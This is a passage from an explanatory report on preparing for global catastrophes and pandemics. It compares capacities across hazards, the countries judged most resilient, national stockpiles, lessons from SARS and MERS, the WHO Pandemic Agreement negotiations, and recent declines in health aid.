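| Food reserves | Useful if people are isolated or transport fails | Needed locally for days or weeks | Needed locally, and worldwide only for a much larger object | Essential; harvests could be poor for several years |
| Backup power | Useful, especially if many workers are ill | Essential for hospitals and phone networks | Essential around the damaged area | Essential where ash falls |
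| Surveillance | Laboratories and case reports | Weather satellites and radar | Telescopes | Ground sensors and gas measurements |
| Evacuation | Rarely useful, and can spread infection | Essential on exposed coasts | Essential if there is warning | Essential near the volcano |

Command and communication are the most general capabilities. They still need practice for different timescales, because a team that runs a three-day evacuation well may have no system for replacing tired staff over two years. Evacuation is useful in three of the four disasters, and some countries practice it often because of typhoons.

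Surveillance is almost entirely specific to each hazard. A telescope that looks for asteroids, for example, cannot detect a virus. But agencies that monitor different hazards can share the procedure that follows a detection, such as who receives the alert, how quickly they must respond and what they tell the public.

The warehouses, lorries and standing supplier contracts behind a stockpile are useful in almost any emergency, but many of the goods are not. Food is the largest gap between ordinary emergency planning and the needs of a global catastrophe. A city cut off by a typhoon needs meals for a week or two, but an eruption that spoiled several harvests would require far larger reserves.

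Factories that can switch products are another kind of general capacity. American car makers built aircraft in the Second World War, and many firms began making disinfectant during COVID-19. Jehn and colleagues report proposals to convert paper mills and breweries to make food if harvests failed. Such conversions have limits; a chip factory can't make vaccines, for example. They would also take time, so engineers would need to draw up designs before the disaster.

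### Whether the lessons of COVID-19 carry over

Rietveld and colleagues expect COVID-19's lessons about government planning and communication to apply to other hazards, but not its lessons about disease control. Stauffer and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that large disasters such as COVID-19 and Ebola show how harm spreads from one system to another, and could reveal "circuit-breaker" actions that stop it.

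The main objection concerns scale. A tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, roughly 36 times the WHO's estimate of excess deaths from COVID-19. Organisations often cope with growing pressure up to a limit, then fail abruptly. A power company may keep running when a tenth of its engineers are ill but shut down when half stay at home. COVID-19 showed how companies handle the first situation, but it is poor evidence about the second. Willis and colleagues likewise conclude that little is known about how communities and governments would react to the most severe events.

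Some lessons from COVID-19 could do harm in a different disaster. The pandemic suggested that strict border control can protect islands. But after an eruption that ruined harvests, many countries would need imports to survive, and governments that kept their food at home could cause famine elsewhere. Jehn and colleagues warn that export bans can spread from one trading partner to another. They credit Russian grain with averting famine in Europe after Tambora's eruption in 1815, though people did starve in parts of the continent. COVID-19 suggests only that an island can benefit from keeping travellers out while it keeps cargo moving.

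The best evidence that lessons transfer between disasters is that similar societies did well in very different ones. Around 536, a series of volcanic eruptions started about two decades of unusual cold. Historical studies that Jehn and colleagues review found that societies coped better if more people took part in politics and authority was shared. During the plague that began a few years later, societies recovered more easily where leaders adapted and did not fight each other. In 2020, more democratic islands kept the virus out better and had fewer deaths.

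If this pattern is real, it is important because political institutions would help against any hazard. But historians know little about how many people died in the sixth century, and they may judge places to have been well governed because they survived. The modern evidence is mixed. China, which is not democratic, kept the virus out for two years. Jehn and colleagues cite research that linked lower inequality to fewer excess deaths in countries that are not islands, but Bollyky's team found no link between inequality and infections.

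Lessons about the administrative failures that the British inquiry found seem most likely to apply to other catastrophes, because such failures cause trouble well before a disaster is severe enough to break institutions. Lessons about how people behave are less certain to apply, since most people followed lockdowns when shops still had food and governments could still pay wages.

### Which places might cope best

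Jehn and colleagues wrote the first review of which parts of the world would be most resilient to a range of global catastrophes. They define *resilience* as a society's ability to maintain vital services and human welfare through a severe shock, recover, and adapt.

The team searched an academic database in October 2024 and found 3,200 documents. One reviewer screened the titles and abstracts, with colleagues checking some of the exclusions, and kept 551. Further reading reduced these to 147 and then 75. Specialists in volcanoes, cyberattacks, food and societal collapse added 77 more, since much relevant research never uses the term "global catastrophic risk". The team listed every factor that the resulting 152 documents linked to resilience. They then counted how often the documents named each country as resilient, and added countries that seemed to fit the factors.

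No country is resilient to everything, but Australia came out best across the widest range of catastrophes. It grows far more food than it needs, has several climate zones and is a long way from most likely nuclear targets. According to the review, it has had no volcanic eruption in the past 11,700 years, and people could move inland from a tsunami. But it depends on trade for some essential goods, and its alliance with the United States could draw it into a nuclear war. New Zealand, Argentina and Brazil were the next best at coping with a loss of sunlight.

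Across all the catastrophes, the review links resilience to democracy, wealth, low inequality, a large industrial base, a remote location and low dependence on trade. Few countries have all of these, and many features that help in one disaster make another worse.

| Feature | How it helps | How it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Being a large island | Officials can control the border in a pandemic, and the sea limits cooling when sunlight falls | Tsunamis, and shortages of fuel or medicine if trade stops |
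| Wind and solar power | Less need for imported fuel | Output falls when particles block sunlight and winds weaken |
| A large industrial base | Factories can make spare parts or new kinds of food | Most industrial countries are in the Northern Hemisphere, where a nuclear winter would probably be worst |
| Trade with distant countries | Food can come from places with a different climate | Long routes may fail when the country needs them most |

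Institutions face a similar conflict over how to organise themselves. The review associates resilience with decentralised decisions, which encourage people to try different solutions, and also with a clear hierarchy between levels of government, which makes coordination easier. Governments can have both if officials agree in advance who decides what. The British inquiry found that officials had not done this.

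Some of the review's more specific findings could help planners. One study in the review suggests that frost during a nuclear winter would reach deep enough to damage most drinking-water systems north of 25 degrees latitude. Another proposes storing food in mountains near the equator, such as around La Paz, Bolivia, where less sunlight would be lost and tsunamis could not reach. The review also highlights places where shipping lanes, cables or other vital infrastructure lie close to volcanoes. The 2022 eruption near Tonga cut the country's international cable but did little damage elsewhere, partly because it was in the middle of the Pacific. An eruption of similar force near a busy strait could disrupt trade worldwide.

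The country results are much weaker than the list of factors. The review included any factor mentioned even once, whether the mention came from data, a model or an argument. Counting a country's mentions partly measures how often researchers have studied it, and islands have attracted a lot of this work, including several papers by Matt Boyd, who co-wrote the review. The team calls its choice of countries illustrative and says a proper ranking would need measured indicators for each factor.

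A ranking would also have limited use for policy, because Australia has only about 0.3% of the world's people and countries in the Northern Hemisphere can't change their location. Governments can store more food and fuel, help factories adapt more quickly, and agree with neighbours to keep trading in a crisis. These are the review's more useful recommendations, and most of them would help in several kinds of catastrophe.

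### What governments have chosen

Many governments begin with a *national risk register*, a list of possible emergencies with estimates of their likelihood and impact. Britain has published one since 2008. A register provides no money or authority, but it influences what other officials plan for, so mistakes in it, such as the British assessment's estimate of 200 deaths from a new disease, can spread to their plans.

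Registers also tend to look only a few years ahead, which makes rare disasters seem negligible. An eruption with a 0.2% chance each year has a 1% chance within five years, but an 18% chance within a century. Stauffer and colleagues argue that governments should give more weight to a hazard's potential to escalate than to how often it occurs. According to Jehn and colleagues, Boyd and Wilson propose a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, who could press ministers about dangers outside the usual planning period.

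The United States has moved away from the all-hazards approach. In March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that gave state and local governments a larger role in preparing for disasters. It directed officials to shift critical infrastructure policy from an "all-hazards" to a "risk-informed" approach, and to produce a national resilience strategy and a risk register. An executive order cannot appropriate money, and a later president can revoke it.

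The two approaches are compatible in principle. Any sensible government spends more on likely and damaging events, and RAND also recommended basing plans on risk assessments. But a risk-informed policy depends on estimates that, for nuclear war, range from negligible to over 80% this century and, for pandemics, depend heavily on the rare worst cases. General capacities are partly insurance against such estimates being wrong. Giving more responsibility to the states may work well for hurricanes in Florida, which has had many. It is less suited to disasters that no state has experienced, especially since nearly all states must balance their budgets and cannot borrow as the federal government can.

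Finland has relied more on physical stocks. Its National Emergency Supply Agency, created in the 1990s, holds reserves of grain, fuel, medical supplies and other essentials, and works with companies to keep supplies moving in a crisis. A levy on energy pays for much of this, so the agency depends less on each year's budget than Mexico's disaster fund did. The system grew out of fears of war and blockade, but the government could open its medical stores when COVID-19 arrived, a rare example of a country using a general reserve in a pandemic.

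Even in Finland, stocks alone were not enough. The head of the country's emergency supply agency resigned in April 2020 over a botched purchase of masks, which suggests that an agency that stores goods well can still be poor at buying them in a panic. Finland's grain reserve has traditionally covered at least six months of normal consumption. If harvests and imports together fell a quarter short of the country's needs, six months of grain would fill the gap for two years, but the cooling after a very large eruption could last longer.

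The European Commission has adopted a more general version of the Finnish approach. It published its Preparedness Union Strategy in March 2025, a few months after Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland, had reported to it on preparedness. The strategy covers natural disasters, pandemics, cyberattacks and war. Its 30 actions include shared stockpiles, a crisis hub in Brussels, and advice that households keep enough supplies for 72 hours. The Commission added a stockpiling strategy in July 2025.

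Its main weakness is limited authority. Civil protection remains a national responsibility in the European Union, so the Commission can coordinate, fund and advise, but usually cannot make a member state build up stocks. Shared stocks also raise the question of who gets supplies first when every member wants the same goods, as they did with masks in 2020. The household advice is cheap and would help in almost any local disaster, because people who can look after themselves for three days leave more help for those who cannot. It would do little in a crisis that lasted for months.

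In 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" for major crises of any kind. It would let him bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies under rules agreed beforehand. The platform would not be a permanent body and would have no power over governments. Some governments still objected, fearing that it would give the secretary-general too much discretion and weaken their control over their own affairs.

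In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, governments accepted a more cautious version, asking the secretary-general to develop procedures for such platforms in consultation with them. Agreed procedures could save time. In early 2020, countries imposed travel limits and lockdowns separately, with little shared information. A platform would suit a pandemic or a global food crisis better than a typhoon, for which the UN already has ways to coordinate relief. It would have no stocks of its own, so any masks or grain would still have to come from the countries that had stored them.

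## Whether past outbreaks led governments to prepare

Governments often promise reform after a disaster, while voters and ministers still remember it. To find out whether the reforms last, we can compare a country's preparations before an outbreak, soon after it, and when the next one arrives. Taiwan and South Korea are the best-known successes. Each changed its laws after a frightening earlier coronavirus outbreak and then did well against COVID-19 in 2020.

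### Taiwan after SARS

SARS infected 346 people in Taiwan in 2003 and killed at least 37. That April, officials in Taipei abruptly sealed off a hospital with about a thousand people inside, and the virus continued to spread among them.

In 2004, after the SARS outbreak, Taiwan's government set up a permanent health command centre. It also revised the Communicable Disease Control Act so that one commander could direct ministries and local governments during an epidemic. The central government, local governments and hospitals all had to keep stocks of protective equipment.

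Officials used these arrangements early in 2020. Inspectors had begun boarding flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and the command centre opened on 20 January, a day before the first confirmed case. A week later, officials linked health-insurance files to immigration records so doctors could see whether a patient had recently travelled to an affected area.

The government had 44 million surgical masks in stock, fewer than two per resident. It banned exports, rationed masks through pharmacies and paid for new production lines, which raised output from about 2 million masks a day to more than 15 million by May. The stockpile was useful mainly because it covered the weeks before the factories caught up.

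Taiwan recorded about 800 cases and seven deaths in 2020, but it did worse later. When the virus got past the border in May 2021, hardly anyone had been vaccinated, and more than 800 people had died by the end of the year. Over 14,000 died in 2022, after the more contagious Omicron variant arrived. SARS had disappeared without a vaccine, so officials had learned a lot from it about borders and masks but little about vaccinating a whole population.

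### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015, a traveller brought MERS to South Korea and visited several hospitals before anyone diagnosed it. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. For more than two weeks the government refused to name the affected hospitals, so people could not avoid them. The reforms that followed dealt with specific failures:

| Problem in 2015 | Change | Use in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
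| Too little testing capacity | Regulators could approve tests quickly in an emergency | They approved the first commercial test 15 days after the first case |
| Officials concealed where patients had been | A law required them to publish patients' movements | Local governments sent the details to people's phones |
| Contact tracers relied on patients' memories | Tracers could obtain phone, bank-card and camera records | They used the records to find contacts |
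| The disease-control agency had little authority | Its head gained vice-ministerial rank, and it opened a 24-hour operations centre | The agency led the early response |

By early March 2020, South Korean laboratories could process about 15,000 tests a day. The country brought a large outbreak in the city of Daegu under control without a national lockdown and recorded about 900 deaths that year in a population of 52 million.

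The reforms had an earlier test in September 2018, when another traveller arrived with MERS. This time health workers isolated him quickly and nobody caught the disease from him. This case is unusually easy to compare with 2015 because the country and the virus were the same. But most people with MERS infect nobody, so luck could also explain why the disease didn't spread.

Other reforms were incomplete. The specialised infectious-disease hospitals promised after MERS had not opened by 2020, and some patients in Daegu died at home waiting for a bed. Masks ran short, and in March the government rationed them by birth year. Neighbours and strangers could sometimes identify patients from the published records of their movements.

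### What else could explain the results

Taiwan and South Korea had several advantages that did not require an earlier epidemic. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed, so both could control arrivals more easily than most countries. Wearing masks was already common in both. Taiwan's vice-president in 2020 was an epidemiologist who had been health minister during part of the SARS outbreak. South Korea had companies that could make tests quickly, as well as the universal health coverage and social protection that the PRIME Commission credited.

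A fairer test would include places that had SARS and did badly, and places that did well without it.

| Place | SARS or MERS beforehand | Reported COVID-19 deaths per million by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | SARS outbreak | 0.3 |
| New Zealand | One probable SARS case, no spread | 5 |
| South Korea | MERS outbreak | 18 |
| Canada | SARS outbreak | About 410 |
| United States | A few SARS cases, no deaths | About 1,050 |

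Canada is the most informative case. SARS killed 44 people in and around Toronto in 2003, and the federal government created a national public health agency the following year. Ontario bought about 55 million N95 masks, then let them expire without replacing them. SARS had spread mainly in hospitals, so the reviews that followed concentrated on hospitals, but in 2020 most of Canada's first-wave COVID-19 deaths were among residents of long-term care homes.

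New Zealand did well with almost no experience of SARS. A past outbreak was neither necessary nor sufficient for success in 2020. Past outbreaks probably still helped Taiwan and South Korea, because officials there used powers that had not existed before those outbreaks. Nobody knows how many lives those powers saved, because their effects cannot be separated from those of closed borders and public caution.

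### The masks bought for influenza

The 2009 influenza pandemic reached almost every country, but far fewer people died than experts had feared. The United States handed out about 85 million N95 masks from its national stockpile, and Congress never provided enough money to replace them all. The stockpile held about 12 million usable N95 masks in early 2020.

France had about a billion surgical masks in 2009 and 117 million at the start of 2020. It ordered 94 million doses of H1N1 flu vaccine in 2009 but used about 6 million, and critics accused the health minister of wasting money. Officials who remembered that dispute had a reason to buy less. Britain's stockpile also lost value over the same years.

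A mild pandemic can leave a country less prepared if people conclude that the government overreacted. France was also less prepared because it had deliberately moved much of the responsibility for masks from the state to employers.

These cases suggest that legal powers last longer than supplies. A law stays in force until legislators repeal it, but masks expire after about five years, and governments must then find the money to replace them, which usually wins few votes. Training and staff probably fall in between.

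### New rules after COVID-19

Governments have changed international law since COVID-19, but slowly. In June 2024, WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them. The amendments create a higher level of alert, the *pandemic emergency*. WHO's director-general can declare one when a disease is at high risk of spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing serious disruption. WHO can therefore issue the alert before the damage occurs, which addresses one of the Independent Panel's complaints about early 2020. But WHO still needs a government's consent to send investigators.

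According to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025), members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty, by consensus on 20 May 2025 after more than three years of talks, and agreed to raise their membership fees by 20%. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted for the agreement, none voted against it, and 11 abstained.

The agreement covers prevention, research, supplies and health workers. Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Why Multilateralism Needs More Solidarity* says it is the first international agreement to oblige countries to work towards making medical products in more places. Wider production would address one cause of the shortages in 2020. The agreement also states that WHO cannot order lockdowns or vaccine mandates.

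None of this is in force. Negotiators got the treaty adopted by postponing its hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (Free Malaysia Today, *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty*, 2026). Countries cannot sign the treaty until they finish the annex.

### The dispute over sharing pathogens

Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and receive some of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The agreement says participating manufacturers should make 20% of their production available to WHO during a pandemic emergency and donate at least half of that.

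In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. After four years of talks, WHO's members agreed on a framework for pandemic influenza, under which manufacturers promise WHO part of their future vaccine output. The framework covers only influenza, so it did not help with COVID-19.

Developing countries want the new system to be enforceable. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*, report that these countries want companies to sign binding contracts when they get access to a pathogen. Both write for Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries. The countries want contracts because a company can design a vaccine from a virus's genetic sequence without handling the virus, and if it can download the sequence anonymously, nobody can later hold it to a promise. Companies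 and wealthy governments worry that strict conditions would slow research when speed matters most.

WHO members missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS) and gave themselves another year. In September they were getting closer on which laboratories and databases would take part and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", but they reached no consensus (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After a ninth round of talks ended in November, members repeated that they would finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

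Even then, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. WHO's tobacco treaty, which needed 40 ratifications, took effect 21 months after adoption. At a similar pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029, nine years after COVID-19 began.

The United States will not be part of the agreement. The Trump administration rejected the amended regulations in July 2025, and the country's withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026. Italy has also refused to support either the amendments or the agreement, arguing that they expand WHO's role at the expense of national sovereignty. The absence of the United States matters most for the agreement's annex, because many of the companies that would have to share vaccines are American. They could still sign contracts with WHO, but the US government would not have to let the doses leave the country.

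### The UN declaration of 2026

World leaders met at the United Nations on 25 September 2026 to approve a declaration on pandemics. The draft, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), acknowledged progress since a similar declaration in 2023 but called the world "still insufficiently prepared". The Independent Panel's *The power to lead for a safer world* (2025) had already described the 2023 declaration as "important words, not enough material progress".

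The meeting ended without agreement. Fletcher (2026), in *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*, quotes the American representative objecting to "divisive ideologies" and to the draft's mention of the unfinished annex. ABC News' *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness* (2026) notes the draft also covered gender equality and access to family planning. The European Union did not block the text but insisted that companies share technology only voluntarily. India said the declaration must not prejudge the talks on the annex.

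The General Assembly adopted the pandemic declaration on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United States voting against and New Zealand and Paraguay abstaining (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus*, 2026). The large majority suggests that most governments still want to be seen to support preparedness. But the declaration is not binding, so the vote committed them to very little.

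### Whether the world is safer

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which had warned in September 2019 of a pandemic, concluded in May 2026 that the world "is not safer from pandemics" in *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), the press release for its report.

*A World on the Edge* (2026), a report by the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), compared the six international health emergencies that WHO had declared for new outbreaks since 2014: Ebola in West Africa, Zika, Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, COVID-19, and mpox twice. The Board's framework has 90 indicators covering the risk of outbreaks, countries' preparedness and the impact of emergencies, but this report concentrated on impact. Analysts combined global databases, national reports and published studies, and sorted trends into improving, worsening or unclear.

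The Week's *Is the world becoming more vulnerable to future pandemics?* (2026) cites an estimate that COVID-19 may cost more than $50 trillion in lost output between 2020 and 2030. It also reports that measures of trust, civil liberties and political polarisation had not returned to their earlier levels by 2024, and that vaccines took 17 months to reach poor countries during COVID-19 but 24 to 27 months during the mpox outbreaks.

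The delay in vaccinating people against mpox is the best evidence that preparedness declined. A suitable vaccine already existed when mpox began to spread in 2022, whereas scientists had to develop the COVID-19 vaccines from scratch. The comparison is imperfect because mpox was much less deadly and governments felt less pressure to hurry.

The broader conclusion is harder to support with this method because the harm from an outbreak depends on the pathogen as well as on preparation, and six emergencies caused by four diseases are too few to separate their effects. The Board also found that WHO detected almost twice as many health emergencies in 2024 as in 2015. That could mean more outbreaks, better detection or both.

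Two of the Board's own cases suggest improvement. Ebola killed about 11,300 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. The Congolese outbreak that began in 2018 killed about a fifth as many, although it took place in a war zone. By then health workers had a vaccine, which they gave to more than 300,000 people. Congo also had far more experience with Ebola than West Africa did, so the vaccine does not explain the whole difference in deaths.

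The gain was also narrow, because the vaccine used in 2018 was designed for the Zaire type of Ebola virus. A different type, Bundibugyo, has caused the outbreak now spreading in Congo, which ABC News describes as the fastest-growing in the history of the disease.

### The fall in health aid

The Board also warned that health aid had fallen to levels last seen in 2009. This matches an early estimate by IHME, whose data many of the cross-country studies used. Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) reports that IHME expected aid to fall by more than a fifth in 2025, to $39.1 billion.

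IHME has since revised the estimate. Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026), by a team from the institute, puts the fall in 2025 at 12%, which took aid to its lowest level since 2012. The OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) estimates a much larger fall because it counts only money that wealthy governments give directly, leaving out foundations and development banks.

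| Estimate | Change in health aid | Lowest since |
|---|---|---|
| IHME, July 2025 | Down by more than 20% in 2025 | About 2009 |
| IHME, October 2026 | Down 12% in 2025, then another 5% in 2026 | 2012, for the 2025 figure |
| OECD, June 2026 | Down 29% to 46% between 2024 and 2026 | 2008 |

Aid in 2026 is about 16% below its 2024 level, according to IHME's newer figures. Britain cut its aid the most this year, by 37%, while the Gates Foundation, Japan and the development banks gave more.

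Poorer countries have tried to fill the gap, and 49 of Africa's 54 countries have raised their own health spending. In low-income countries, government spending per person grew by an average of 8% a year between 2024 and 2026, but total health spending per person still fell by 3% a year.

Most health aid pays for things other than pandemic preparedness, such as treating HIV and malaria, so these totals do not measure readiness directly. But according to the OECD, outside money pays for almost 80% of preparedness in low-income countries. The OECD projects that health aid will fall by 47% in Congo and 54% in Uganda, the two countries dealing with Ebola.

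### What has improved

Vaccine technology is the clearest gain since COVID-19. Factories can adapt an mRNA vaccine to a new virus by changing the vaccine's genetic sequence, and regulators now have years of data on the safety of mRNA vaccines. In August 2026, Down To Earth reported the first American approval of an mRNA vaccine for influenza, the disease most likely to cause another pandemic. Governments and companies have also adopted the 100 Days Mission, a goal of having vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of a new threat. The first COVID-19 vaccine approved in the West took about 11 months.

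The share of countries that could sequence a virus's genome also rose, from 54% in March 2021 to 68% by January 2022, according to WHO. In *When the next health crisis strikes, will we be ready* (2026), Grais, Nemer and Yazdanpanah count cheaper sequencing among the main advances since 2020, though they do not think the world is ready.

These gains also need continued funding. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness* cites a finding by the secretariat of the 100 Days Mission that research spending on pandemic products kept falling through 2024, most steeply for treatments. Few candidate products were getting past early development. Budget cuts may shut down factories and trial networks, even though the knowledge of how to make an mRNA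 vaccine will remain.

### Fading attention or slow progress

The Board's 2019 report, quoted in NACCHO's *A World at Risk*, described a "cycle of panic and neglect" in which governments spend heavily during a crisis and forget about it afterwards. The mask stockpiles and health aid both fit this pattern.

The other view is that reform is slow but cumulative. SARS led governments to rewrite the International Health Regulations in 2005, Ebola led to a fund for epidemic vaccines, and COVID-19 led to the Pandemic Fund and a treaty that is almost finished. Each was too weak for the next emergency, but governments did not have to start from nothing.

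Past outbreaks did lead governments to prepare, but some kinds of preparation have faded faster than others. Laws, institutions and scientific knowledge have mostly lasted, while money and supplies have not. This is risky because a command centre with legal authority can do little without tests or masks to send out.

Some of the evidence for fading attention is weaker than it looks because it measures the fall from a peak. The OECD notes that health aid from governments is 63% below its 2022 level, but spending should fall after an emergency. It is better to compare current spending with spending before the crisis. If spending settles above its old level, the crisis has produced a lasting gain, even after a steep fall from the peak. Health aid is now below its 2019 level, so it has declined by this measure too.

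To judge preparedness itself, researchers would need yearly figures from before an outbreak until at least ten years after it. Useful measures would include unexpired stocks, laboratory capacity, filled disease-control posts and money actually spent. Comparing countries that an outbreak hit with similar countries that it missed would help separate the outbreak's effect from general progress. Researchers could also track how quickly countries detect and respond to ordinary outbreaks, which are common enough to reveal a trend. The existing 7-1-7 target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to report it and seven more to begin an effective response.

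Such data may become harder to get. The Monitoring Board's mandate ends in 2026, and Health Policy Watch reports that the secretariat of the 100 Days Mission will also close soon. The Board has asked for a permanent, independent successor. It could be expected to favour having a successor, but without one, a decline in preparedness could go unnoticed until the next pandemic, as happened with many of the masks bought after 2009.
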